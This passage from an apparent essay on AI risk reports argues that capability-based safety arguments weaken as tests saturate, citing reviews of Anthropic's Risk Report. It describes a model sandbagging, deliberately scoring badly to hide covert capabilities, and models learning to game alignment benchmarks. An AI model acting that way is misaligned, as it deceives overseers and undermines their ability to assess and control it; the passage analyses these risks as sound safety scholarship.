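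Their reasoning is sound, but only while a model with a harmful goal would be unlikely to succeed. A catastrophe of this kind requires a model to have a harmful goal and be able to act on it without anyone stopping it. Suppose the probability of a harmful goal is 10%, and a model with such a goal would succeed 1% of the time. The risk is then 0.1%, and nobody has to settle what the model's goal is. But if a later model would succeed 50% of the time, the risk is 5%, even though the evidence about goals hasn't changed.

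This margin seems to be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later and based on much greater access, covers the related risk that models will speed up AI research. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The blogger points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area have saturated. Once models get nearly full marks, a test no longer shows their limits, so it can't support an argument that depends on those limits.

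The argument is also weak because a model with strong covert capabilities could hide them by scoring badly on purpose. The evidence for limited capability is therefore least trustworthy when the model has a goal to hide, which is the only case where that evidence matters. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

If a diagnosis can no longer rest on evidence about capability, it will have to rest on evidence about goals. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this evidence is good enough yet because, she writes, there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models better behaved or only taught them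 to do well on those benchmarks.
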